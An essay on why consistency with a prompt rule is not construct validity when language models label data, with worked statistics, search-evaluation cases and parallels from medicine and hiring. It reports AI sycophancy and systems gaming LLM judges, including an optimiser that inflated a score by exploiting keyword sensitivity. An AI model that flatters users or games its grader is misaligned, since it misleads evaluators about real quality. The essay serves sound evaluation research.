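# Why consistency with a prompt rule is not construct validity when a language model labels data

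## Labelling data with a language model and checking the labels

Labelling, which social scientists also call coding or annotation, means sorting texts into categories to count and compare them. A political scientist may want to know which of 100,000 posts attack an opponent, and a company may want to know how often its chatbot flatters people. For decades, crowd workers, students or experts read each text and picked a category. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share of this work because they follow instructions in ordinary language and cost little. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label slightly over 200,000 texts for about $420.

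A researcher writes a prompt rule, the instruction that tells the model when to assign a label, and a program sends it to the model together with one text at a time. The model returns a word or a number, which the program records as the text's label. Some prompt rules are a single question. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, quote a prompt that asked whether a post was offensive and asked for a 1 or a 0, without defining "offensive". A long, detailed rule is called a codebook. The prompt in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) is closer to a codebook. It counts an assistant as sycophantic only if the assistant endorses the user's opinion as its own view and abandons a position it took earlier in the conversation. Other clauses cover replies that contradict themselves and replies that repeat the earlier answer verbatim,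 and they specify which differences in spacing and punctuation a "verbatim" reply may have.

Several choices that affect the labels are easy to miss in a finished study. The researcher picks a model and version, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The researcher also decides what to do when the model refuses to answer. In one study that Desai and colleagues reviewed, the researchers dropped posts that triggered a content filter, while in another they repeated the request until the model returned a number. If sensitive topics trigger the filter more often, dropping those posts skews any later counts.

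Researchers can then use the labels as data in a study. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), for example, used a model to sort conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into work, coursework and personal use. The labels can also train a classifier, a smaller program that learns to reproduce them. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, suggests this for very large collections, since such a program is fast and can run on an average laptop. The classifier will reproduce the labels' mistakes too. In a safety evaluation, developers use the labels to measure how often a model behaves badly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, used one of OpenAI's small models to judge whether replies conformed to the user's beliefs.

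### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to know how often its assistant is sycophantic, and has a language model label a large batch of the assistant's replies. The company considers the assistant sycophantic when it answers differently because the user voiced an opinion. This is the construct, the property the company wants to measure, and its definition doesn't depend on the prompt or the labelling model. The prompt gives a simpler rule, which is to mark as sycophantic any reply that agrees with the user's stated opinion.

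A reply can easily fit the rule but not the construct. Suppose a user says that vaccines do not cause autism and asks what the assistant thinks, and the assistant agrees. The reply is sycophantic under the rule but not under the construct, because the assistant would have said the same thing if the user had given no opinion.

The company is fictional, but published papers use similar rules. *Don't Blame The Preferences* counts a reply as sycophantic, in one of its tests, if it aligns with the user's stated beliefs. The judge prompt in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reserves its sycophancy category for replies in which the model "agrees with, validates, or adopts the user's premise", though it adds a line about prioritising appeasement. The construct is also similar to the one in *Pander Score* (2026), which is support for a factual claim that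 tracks the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied.

A careful reader often can't tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement by the reply alone. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* that the two can look identical in the output. To separate them, they used information from outside the reply. They chose questions with a known answer, such as 18 minus 12, and kept only those that the model answered correctly when no user opinion was present. If the model then agreed with a user who insisted the answer was 5, they called it sycophantic agreement, and if it agreed with a user who gave the correct answer, they called it genuine agreement.

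There is also no settled definition of sycophancy that the company could have borrowed. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have applied the term to behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim, praising excessively and holding back corrective feedback. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) sorted the existing measurements into five approaches, including labelling by a second model. They noted that none of the work they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour.

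### Scoring labels against a reference

A researcher checks labels by comparing them with reference labels for the same texts, which are treated as the right answers. These reference labels are often called a gold standard, and people usually supply them. Continuing the invented example, suppose the company asks trained readers to label 1,000 of the replies and compares their labels with the model's.

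| | Readers: sycophantic | Readers: not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: sycophantic | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Model: not sycophantic | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the labels match the reference, here 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. A program that never marked a reply as sycophantic would also score 0.90, because 900 of the replies are not sycophantic. Törnberg warns against relying on accuracy for this reason.

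Precision and recall measure how well the model labels the rare category. Precision is the share of items marked by the model that are also marked in the reference, here 60 of 120, or 0.50. Recall is the share of items marked in the reference that the model also marked, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. So although the model's accuracy is 90%, half of the company's alarms are false and the model misses four in ten of the cases it should catch.

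Cohen's kappa takes a different route and corrects for luck. Two labellers who both say "not sycophantic" most of the time will agree often even if neither looks at the text. The formula, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets it out, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side uses each label. In the example p_o is 0.90. By chance, both sides would say "sycophantic" 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of the time and "not sycophantic" 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792 of the time, so p_e is 0.804. Kappa is then 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49. The labels achieve roughly half of the agreement that was left to achieve beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is where the program that never marks anything ends up.

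Accuracy also exceeds kappa in published checks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) compared a model's labels with the majority view of three human raters on 560 messages and found an accuracy of 77.9% but a kappa of 0.566. The labels were yes-or-no and the model marked about half the sample positive, so chance alone would produce agreement about half the time. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports an accuracy of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.82 for its three-way split, which imply chance agreement of about a third. That check covered 194 conversations, after one of the study's authors had labelled them without seeing the model's answers and dropped the ambiguous ones.

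In the chat-log study, two authors read every message that the model had marked as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, because these categories were sensitive. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal-thought labels, a precision of about 85%, and 82 of the 133 violent-thought labels, about 62%. Recall is unknown because nobody read all the messages the model had not marked.

How well a model labels text depends heavily on the task. Pangakis and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 27 labelling tasks from published social science and scored its output against the original human labels. Median accuracy was 0.85, but precision or recall fell below 0.5 in nine of the tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date and the exact figures matter little now, but the spread is a good reason to distrust any general claim that a model can label text.

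### Reliability and construct validity

All of these measures count matches with the reference labels without testing those labels. Whether a match is meaningful depends on what the reference labels reflect, and the social sciences have two older ideas for examining that.

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel measurements agree with each other. Construct validity is how far a measurement reflects the construct it is said to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) pass on a shorthand in which reliability means that a measurement can be repeated and validity means that it is right. They stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and that researchers support claims of it with several kinds of evidence.

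The height on a dating profile is a reliable measure but not a valid one. A man who fills in a second profile next month will probably enter the same number, but that number is probably too high, and asking him again won't correct it. Jacobs and Wallach cite research that found both men and women overstating their height on dating sites, men more often and by more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models as judges, treats random error, which makes repeated results scatter, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes results the same way each time, as a problem of validity.

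Reliability is easy to measure with a language model, since one can run it again. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times with some randomness switched on, and 85.1% of texts got the same label every time. Accuracy on those texts was 19.4 percentage points higher than on the rest, so it makes sense to send unstable labels to a human for review. But stability is evidence only about random error. In the invented example, the labelling model could follow its rule perfectly and mark the vaccine reply as sycophantic in all of a hundred runs, and the label would still be wrong about the construct.

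### What researchers do in practice

Desai and colleagues give the best available picture of how published studies label data with language models and check the labels. They searched 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals of political science, psychology, sociology and general social science, and found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those 27 papers contained 50 separate measurement tasks. Three of the journals, all in sociology, had no such papers. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of the tasks and stood in for survey respondents in the other three.

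For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers did not try to define the concept and referred to it by a word or short phrase. The prompts for only four tasks included a detailed definition, with criteria for what to include and what to leave out. Without a definition, whatever criterion the model applies takes its place. Desai and colleagues think this is a bigger problem with models than with human coders, who may share a discipline and can meet to discuss hard cases. They see a definition mainly as something for researchers to check the labels against, and do not insist that it go into the prompt.

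Most tasks had some kind of check. In 39 of them, the researchers compared the labels with a reference (a chart in the same paper shows 38). The reference came from people in 30 tasks, as annotations or survey answers. In 16 tasks it came from other computational methods, such as a trained classifier or a program that counts words from a fixed dictionary, either instead of human labels or alongside them. These figures add up to 46, so at least seven tasks used both.

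The quality of these comparisons varied widely. Researchers who built or adapted their own tool to supply the reference consistently tested it first, but in six of the eight tasks that used an off-the-shelf tool, nobody had checked that it worked on the material at hand. Some human references covered only a tiny sample, in one case 50 of 68,000 posts. Many comparisons used percent agreement, which does not correct for chance.

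Eight tasks, in six papers, had no reported validation, and five of those tasks produced measurements for the paper's main analysis. Some authors validated one task but not another, which suggests to Desai and colleagues that the omissions were sometimes due to priorities rather than a lack of methods.

The corpus is small, and more than half of the tasks come from a single journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It also generally leaves out studies of how models behave, so it doesn't cover sycophancy evaluations like the company's, for which there is no comparable count.

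In seven tasks in the survey, researchers used the model's labels as the reference for checking some other method. This practice could easily lead to checking a model against itself. Suppose the company decides that trained readers are too slow, and uses labels that the same model gave under the same rule as its reference. It can still calculate accuracy and kappa, and both will very likely be high, but they will only measure how well the model agrees with itself.

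## What a score against the model's own labels measures

A score is circular when its reference labels came from the model or prompt rule being tested. The most obvious case is rerunning the labelling model and counting matches, as the company has just done, which is a good measure of reliability. Other circular scores are easier to mistake for a test of the labels, because they put a second program or a new batch of texts between the model and its own output.

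Suppose the company trains a small classifier on 80% of the labels and tests it on the remaining 20%. The test labels come from the same large model under the same rule as the training labels, so the score measures how well the classifier predicts the large model's answers on texts outside its training set. The company needs that score if it wants to replace the expensive model with the cheap classifier.

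Texts that a model writes on request can have the same effect. The company might ask the labelling model for 500 sycophantic replies and 500 ordinary ones, use the type requested as the correct label for each reply, and count how often the model's own label matches. If the model treats any agreement with the user as sycophancy, it will write agreeable replies when asked for sycophantic ones and later label them sycophantic. The score will be close to perfect despite this error.

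Testing a system on generated texts isn't necessarily circular. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design-software company Canva tests its search function. A language model generates a document, some decoys and a query from an imagined user who wants to find the document again, so Canva knows the right answer before the search begins. Canva based the material on aggregate statistics about real users and kept language models out of the search function. It then ran experiments with people, which could expose faults in the synthetic test.

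A score can also be circular when developers use a language model to sort a search engine's results and then use the same model to grade the sorting. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) treats any use of the grading model inside the graded system as training on the test set. Dietz and colleagues point out that developers can do this without noticing, for instance by training on data influenced by the grading model. They add that a secret answer key written by people offers little protection if a model could have guessed it.

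### A published case

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) studies cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking such as concluding from one failed interview that one will never get a job. It uses 2,530 messages from Therapist Q&A, a public collection, which earlier researchers had labelled with ten kinds of distortion. Where two annotators read the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time. The human labels were therefore a poor reference, and Sharma and colleagues had good reason to look for a more consistent one.

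They ran each message five times through every combination of two OpenAI models (GPT-4 and GPT-4o), two temperatures and two prompts. The prompts named the ten distortions without defining them. Agreement between runs, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.78 for GPT-4 at the lower temperature and as low as 0.52 for GPT-4o at the higher one. They kept only labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs, which excluded messages without a stable label, 161 of them in the most consistent setting.

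They then trained small classifiers on either the models' labels or the human ones and compared their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. In the most consistent setting, a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.838 at detecting whether a message contained any distortion, against 0.768 for one trained on human labels. For naming the main distortion, the scores were 0.559 and 0.384. But each classifier was tested on labels from the same source as its training labels, so the comparison shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. Labels from someone who marked every message containing the word "should" would be even easier to predict, whether or not they were correct.

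The researchers warned that these scores were not directly comparable, and corrected them for chance with a formula modelled on kappa. The gap remained, at 0.438 against 0.257 for the main distortion. The correction adjusts for how common each label is, but each classifier is still scored against its own set of labels. The researchers report no score for a GPT-4-trained classifier on the human labels, though such a score would have shown little because the human labels are so noisy.

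A table in the paper's appendix compares GPT-4 and GPT-4o at the same prompt and temperature. GPT-4 marked 959 messages as "emotional reasoning", which means treating a feeling as proof of a fact, and GPT-4o marked 296. For "labeling", which means defining a person by a single trait, GPT-4 marked 53 messages and GPT-4o marked 347. GPT-4's five runs agreed closely on both categories, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.87. The two models evidently applied different criteria under the same names, and rerunning either one could not show which was closer to what psychologists mean.

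Sharma and colleagues made one check that didn't use the model's own labels as the standard. They picked 101 messages on which GPT-4's labels and the human labels had nothing in common, and asked three people with psychology training, one of them a co-author, which label they agreed with, without telling them which came from the model. Their choices split almost evenly between the two sources, and they agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.20. One of them rejected both labels in 45% of cases. The researchers concluded that the check could neither prove nor disprove the validity of either set. It also couldn't have given an accuracy for the whole collection, because it covered only disagreements and deliberately included more of the rare labels. The researchers call reliability a necessary first step towards validity, which is fair, but the runs and the classifier scores are evidence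 only about reliability.

### Why the score leaves construct accuracy open

Construct accuracy is the share of labels that match the true value of the construct. The argument that a circular score can't establish it has four premises:

1. The reference labels are outputs of the model under the prompt rule.
2. The labels under test are outputs of the same kind. They come from a second run of the model, or from a program that someone fitted to its first run.
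3. The score depends only on these two sets of labels. Accuracy, precision, recall and kappa all follow from counting how the two sets overlap, and none of those counts records whether a reply really was sycophantic.
4. The construct can therefore affect the score only through the model's reading, the criterion that the model in fact applies when given the rule.

A good reading and a bad one can therefore produce the same score, and the score alone is compatible with any level of construct accuracy. Suppose someone at the company pastes in the wrong prompt, one that asks whether the reply contains a question. Agreement between runs would probably go up, since questions are easy to spot, but the labels would be nearly useless for studying sycophancy.

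Language models usually interpret instructions well, so when a model applies a sensible rule consistently, it is often reasonable to assume that its labels are probably fine. Confidence in that assumption comes from earlier comparisons with something outside the model, and a score against the model's own labels adds nothing to it.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing chose a prompt by how well its labels agreed with feedback from real searchers. They found that the model then did substantially better than outside human labellers, and they still regularly check its labels against those of trained assessors. These comparisons give people at Bing reason to trust the labels, and would do so even if nobody had ever run the model twice to see whether its labels matched.

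That trust doesn't automatically extend to another model or construct. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with human assessors in judging whether passages were relevant to search queries. The models called 19% to 45% of passages relevant when the assessors had not, and made the opposite error on 2% to 11%. Kappa was between 0.16 and 0.42. In these yes-or-no judgments, the models' average probability for their answers was above 95% whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence didn't help identify errors. Larger models would likely do better, but these models tended to overstate relevance, and comparing a model's labels with its own can't detect a consistent bias.

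There is a further problem with the reply, which is that it concerns only how well the model reads the rule. The company's rule is itself wrong about the vaccine conversation, and a model that reads the rule better will only repeat that mistake more dependably. (Whether a model applies a rule as written is a separate matter and needs its own test.)

### What a high score does and does not rule out

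For labels with two categories, algebra gives the exact limits. Let a be the rate at which a system agrees with the reference labels, v the rate at which those labels match the construct, and s the system's accuracy on the construct. Let x be the share of items on which the system agrees with the label and the label is correct.

With only two possible answers, the system can be right in two ways. It can agree with a correct label, which happens on a share x of the items, or it can disagree with a wrong one. The share of items on which it disagrees with a wrong label is whatever remains after removing the items where it agrees and those where the label is correct, counting the overlap once, which is 1 − a − v + x. Adding the two gives

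s = 1 − a − v + 2x

The overlap x can't be larger than the smaller of a and v. It also can't be smaller than a + v − 1, or than zero. Putting in these extremes gives

|a + v − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − v|

With more than two categories, the upper limit still holds, but the lower limit can drop because a system that disagrees with a wrong label may assign a different wrong label.

Suppose the trained readers in the running example were right about every reply. The labels' accuracy of 0.90 is then their construct accuracy v, even though half of the 120 replies that the model marked are false alarms. If the company trains a classifier that agrees with the labels on 98% of replies, the limits put its construct accuracy between 0.88 and 0.92. The program that always answers "no" scores 0.90, which is in the middle of that range.

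The range is narrow only because v, the accuracy of the labels, is known here. A classifier that agrees with 98% of the labels has an accuracy within 0.02 of v, so if v were 0.70, the classifier's accuracy would be between 0.68 and 0.72. If v is unknown, the classifier's accuracy could be anywhere from 0, which is possible if 2% of the labels are right, to 1, which is possible if 98% are.

Precision, recall and kappa are no better than plain agreement here, because they are computed from the same counts. Suppose two classifiers copy the model's labels, except that each clears 20 of the 120 replies the model marked as sycophantic. Both get the same scores, even if the 20 replies cleared by classifier A were false alarms and the 20 cleared by classifier B really were sycophantic.

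| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| **Against the model's labels** | | |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Against the construct** | | |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.33 |

A and B have the same result on every circular score, but A is better than the labels it learned from, and B is worse than the program that always answers "no". To choose between them, the company has to find out which of the cleared replies were sycophantic, which the labels don't show.

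A low score is more informative. Where two runs of a model disagree on a yes-or-no label, exactly one of them is right, and where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their average construct accuracy therefore can't exceed (1 + a)/2, where a is the share of labels on which they agree. If the company's model agreed with itself on only 70% of replies, its labels could be at most 85% accurate on average, and the company would know that without consulting anyone. Rerunning a model is therefore a cheap way to reject bad labels. At an agreement of 0.98, though, average accuracy could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99.

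### Grading a system with the judge it contains

So far the system under test has only copied the labels, but a product can also use them to improve itself. Suppose the company adds its labelling model to the assistant as a filter that discards every reply it marks as sycophantic. Out of 1,000 replies, 880 get through, and 40 of those are sycophantic. The true rate has fallen from 10% to about 4.5%, which benefits users. But if the company measures the result with the same model, and the model gives each reply the same label as before, the company will report a rate of zero.

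Search researchers have tried this arrangement on real systems. They call a model that grades outputs a judge. Their best-documented case involves UMBRELA, an open-source judge that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Researchers used it in the 2024 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Participants each submitted a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA graded the submissions, and human assessors graded them separately for 27 of the queries.

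The grades feed into a measure called NDCG, for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a system for putting the best passages near the top. In its simplest form, each passage's grade is divided by a discount that grows with its position i in the list, and the results are added up:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Dividing this sum by the sum for the best possible order gives NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. If a system returns three passages with grades 3, 0 and 2, its sum is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order would be 3, 2, 0, with a sum of about 4.26, so its NDCG is about 0.94. Both sums depend on the grades, so the same list can have a different NDCG under UMBRELA's grades than under human assessors' grades.

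On the original submissions, the two sets of grades mostly ranked the systems in the same order. Upadhyay and colleagues, who developed UMBRELA, concluded that it could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this with a simulation in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They re-sorted every submitted list by UMBRELA's grades, leaving passages with equal grades in their original order. Then they scored the new lists twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the human ones.

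Re-sorting consistently improved the systems' scores under the human grades. A model that judges relevance well also sorts well by relevance, and Clarke and Dietz accept that developers have good reason to use one. But twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95, close to perfect, under UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human grades.

UMBRELA's ranking of the systems also agreed less with the human ranking after re-sorting. Clarke and Dietz measured agreement before and after with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

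| Systems compared | Tau, original lists | Tau, re-sorted lists |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the two rankings disagreed on 18% of pairs, up from 8%. Among the top five, they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs (a tau of −0.40).

Circularity does not explain all of this. Model judges tend to give higher grades than people do, even to systems that contain no language model. In tests by Balog and colleagues, a traditional keyword search called BM25 had an NDCG of 0.51 under human grades and 0.71 under grades from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. This tendency probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.95 and 0.70. Agreement among the top 20 was also poor before the re-sorting, and it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Sorting every system's list by the same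 grades also makes the systems more alike, so 27 queries may be too few to rank them reliably. The drop across the top 60 is better evidence, as is the fact that twelve systems appeared to have almost no room for improvement when human assessors saw plenty.

Clarke and Dietz also describe a real case in which one team in the evaluation set out to exploit the judge. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt from an earlier study. It then had the model compare the best passages in pairs. The resulting list ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under the human assessors. The team didn't use UMBRELA's prompt, so a system can benefit from a judge's errors without containing an exact copy of the judge.

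Balog and colleagues found the same thing under more controlled conditions. They built an ideal ranking directly from human grades, using only passages that the keyword search had already found, and compared it with rankings by several language models. On queries from 2019, the ideal ranking had an NDCG of 0.89 under human grades, compared with 0.75 for the best model. Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades reversed the order, giving the ideal ranking 0.86 and that model 0.95. Under Gemini's grades, all the language models' rankings scored above the ideal one, including those by models from a different family. Writing style doesn't seem to be the reason, because Gemini's grades did not shift in favour of passages that the researchers had a model rewrite.

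A ranking made from human grades is bound to score well against human grades. Each answer key in this experiment gave higher scores to the rankings closest to it, and the scores alone can't show which key is better. Clarke and Dietz prefer the human key for search because search exists to give people information they need, and only those people can tell whether a passage was useful.

### The answer key as a ceiling

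Soboroff (2024) generalizes this argument in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. A search system and an assessor both predict which documents are relevant. Evaluators treat one set of predictions as the truth and measure the other against it, and they could just as easily swap the two and grade the assessor. The result, he writes, is a measurement "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe".

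The answer key therefore sets a ceiling on measured performance. Soboroff proves that, on a measure like NDCG, no ranking can score higher than one that places every document marked relevant in the key ahead of all the others. If a new system finds a relevant document that isn't marked relevant in the key and ranks it near the top, the evaluation counts that document as irrelevant and the system's score drops. If a language model wrote the key, a better model released next year will look worse than the old one wherever it corrects the old one's mistakes.

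In the running example, a perfect detector of sycophancy would agree with the company's labels on only 90% of replies, and the always-"no" program on 88%. Classifier B, which copies the labels and discards 20 real cases, would score highest, at 98%, so a company that chose by this score would buy the wrong product.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the labels are and how far apart the systems are. By the limits above, a system's agreement with the labels can differ from its construct accuracy by at most 1 − v, so scores against the labels are sure to put two systems in the right order if their construct accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − v). That gap would have to exceed 20 percentage points with the company's labels, but only two points with labels that were 99% accurate. This is a worst case, and the order is often right even when the gap is smaller. It is consistent with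 the UMBRELA results, where the judge could separate good systems from bad ones but had trouble with the best.

Soboroff accepts that human answer keys also impose a ceiling, and calls "super-human" scores on such benchmarks a measurement error. He objects to a model-written key because it makes the model's performance the ideal, when the model is often part of the systems under evaluation. He argues that if people believed a model was such a good assessor, they would use it as the search system.

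The obvious answer to that last point is that the company may trust a large model but be unable to afford running it on every reply. It then makes sense to measure how closely a cheap classifier imitates the large model. Soboroff regards cost as an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will probably solve. He also allows some exceptions. A model can write the answer key if it has information that the systems being evaluated lack, for example from training on human judgments for the same queries. Model-written labels may also be good enough as noisy training data, where no one relies on them for a rigorous evaluation.

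### How systems adapt to their judge

A comparison with human assessors can show that a judge works well today. Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that such a result becomes outdated because the judge's success changes the systems it will have to grade. Researchers first compare the judge with human assessors on existing systems, few of which contain a judge. The two agree well, so the judge gains a good reputation. Developers then discover that a similar judge improves their own products when they use it to sort results or select training data. As more developers do this, scores depend more on a system's access to the judge's signal and less on how well the system serves people. Inferior systems may then rank highest, and companies may deploy them.

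Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a keyword search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but no one would conclude that it was the perfect search engine.

Good evidence supports the first half of this account. The original TREC submissions show the early agreement, and the re-sorting experiment shows both the real improvement and the distorted scores that result when the same judge is used for grading. The claim that whole fields will end up promoting worse systems is still a prediction, but a system can drift towards its judge quickly and without anyone intending it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser raised a system's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by exploiting the judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, and nothing in the scores showed that the gain was spurious.

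Dietz doubts that evaluators could stay ahead of developers for long by using several judges, varying the prompts or keeping the labels secret, since developers can build the same measures into their systems. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language companion to the paper, adds that judges from different companies still share much of their training data. Developers can train on old human labels as easily as on a model's, but they can't build in a person's judgment of an output that doesn't exist yet. Dietz therefore asks for new human judgments of the current systems in every round of evaluation.

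## What makes a standard independent of the labels it checks

Dietz's request for new human judgments assumes that people are independent of the system they are judging. They often are, but a person who works from the company's prompt rule, or who sees the model's label before choosing one, can repeat the model's mistakes as closely as a second run of the model would.

A reference counts as an external standard if it meets three conditions. First, whoever set its values did not use the labels, the prompt rule or the model under test. Second, the values depend on the construct. Third, the labels do not share the reference's errors.

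A reference can meet one condition and fail another. If the company labeled each reply by tossing a coin, the model would have no influence on the labels, but they would be unrelated to sycophancy. Readers who have never heard of the model may still treat a warm tone as flattery, as the model does. The company can usually find out whether the model played a part in a reference by asking how the reference was made. The other two conditions are matters of degree and harder to check.

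### The same fault in medicine and hiring

Medical researchers call one form of circularity incorporation bias. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) write that a test will look more accurate than it is if a positive result on it helps decide whether a patient counts as ill. They mention a study that reported how well a blood marker, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events. These included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin.

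The fault is harder to see when the standard is a doctor's judgment. In a study of heart failure that Kohn and colleagues discuss, two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis from each patient's chart. The researchers hid the blood test under study from them but not the chest x-ray, then reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. The diagnosis was independent of the blood test but not of the x-ray, because the cardiologists had used the x-ray to make it.

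A tuberculosis study shows how large the effect can be. *Accuracy of Xpert Ultra in Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis among Children* (Ssengooba, Iragena and colleagues, 2020) evaluated Ultra, a test that detects the bacterium's DNA, on samples from 353 Ugandan children. The study's first reference counted a child as having tuberculosis if bacteria grew from the sample in a laboratory culture. Its second reference counted a child as having it if any test was positive, including Ultra itself and an older DNA test called Xpert. The middle column below uses every test except Ultra, and its figures follow from the study's counts. Specificity is the share of children without tuberculosis who test negative.

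| | Culture only | Culture or Xpert | Any test, including Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children counted as ill | 31 | 33 | 50 |
| Ultra's recall | 18/31 (58%) | 19/33 (58%) | 36/50 (72%) |
| Ultra's precision | 18/36 (50%) | 19/36 (53%) | 36/36 (100%) |
| Ultra's specificity | 304/322 (94%) | 303/320 (95%) | 303/303 (100%) |

In the last column, Ultra could not produce a false positive, because every child who tested positive on Ultra was counted as ill. A test that picked children at random would also have had 100% precision if the researchers had included its results in the reference. Recall rises because the last column counts the 17 children who tested positive only on Ultra as cases that Ultra detected.

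Ssengooba and colleagues acknowledged this risk and had reasons for taking it. Culture can miss up to 40% of lung tuberculosis in children, and every child in the study had symptoms serious enough for a doctor to start treatment. The 17 may well have been ill, in which case the first two columns make Ultra look worse than it is. But the evidence that they were ill comes from their symptoms and from what is known about DNA tests, and the score of 100% adds nothing to it.

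*Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, a review of a practice in traditional Chinese medicine, found that the syndrome diagnoses used as the standard either included the tongue signs being tested or did not clearly exclude them. It concludes that this may have inflated the accuracy figures by an unknown amount, and that no statistical adjustment made while pooling the studies can restore the missing independence.

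Personnel psychologists similarly validate a hiring test by comparing its scores with a criterion, a measure of success that the employer cares about. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives training grades and supervisor ratings as examples. If a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making, the rating may reflect the score as much as the employee's ability. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, calls this criterion contamination. The test will then seem to predict good performance partly because its score influenced the rating.

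As early as 1950, Brogden and Taylor complained in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* that psychologists kept insisting on validation but had made little systematic effort to work out how to construct a criterion.

### Separate sources with the same errors

Hiding the test result from whoever sets the standard prevents contamination, but the test and the standard can still share errors. Kohn and colleagues give an example from whooping cough. Researchers ran three kinds of test on 212 patients with bad coughs and concluded that 27 had the disease. A DNA test had found 10 of the 27, a recall of 37%, and a bacterial culture had found eight. The DNA test caught five of the eight culture-positive patients, so its recall would have been 62.5% if the researchers had used the culture as their standard.

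Neither test used the other's result. But a mild or early infection is hard for any test to detect, and 14 of the 27 patients tested negative on both. If the culture alone were the standard, those 14 would count as healthy, and their negative DNA results would count as correct. The numbers are small, but the error is in the direction one would expect when two tests miss the same patients.

Unrelated errors lower the score instead. Suppose the company's labels and its readers are each correct on 90% of replies, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no label, they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). The score is then 0.82, which understates the labels' accuracy of 0.90. If the two are wrong about exactly the same replies, the score is 1.00, although the labels are no more accurate. Kohn and colleagues consider shared errors more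 common in medicine.

### Four candidates

Researchers who want to check a model's labels usually turn to one of four kinds of reference.

| Reference | Fixed without the labels, rule or model? | Depends on the construct? | Free of shared errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Only if labellers do not get the prompt rule or any model's output | As far as labellers can recognise the construct in the text | Often not |
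| Recorded outcomes | Yes, unless someone acted on the labels | Partly, since other causes affect them | Usually |
| Answers known by construction | Yes, if the model did not write the texts | If the texts express what their author intended | Usually, though easy cases can hide errors |
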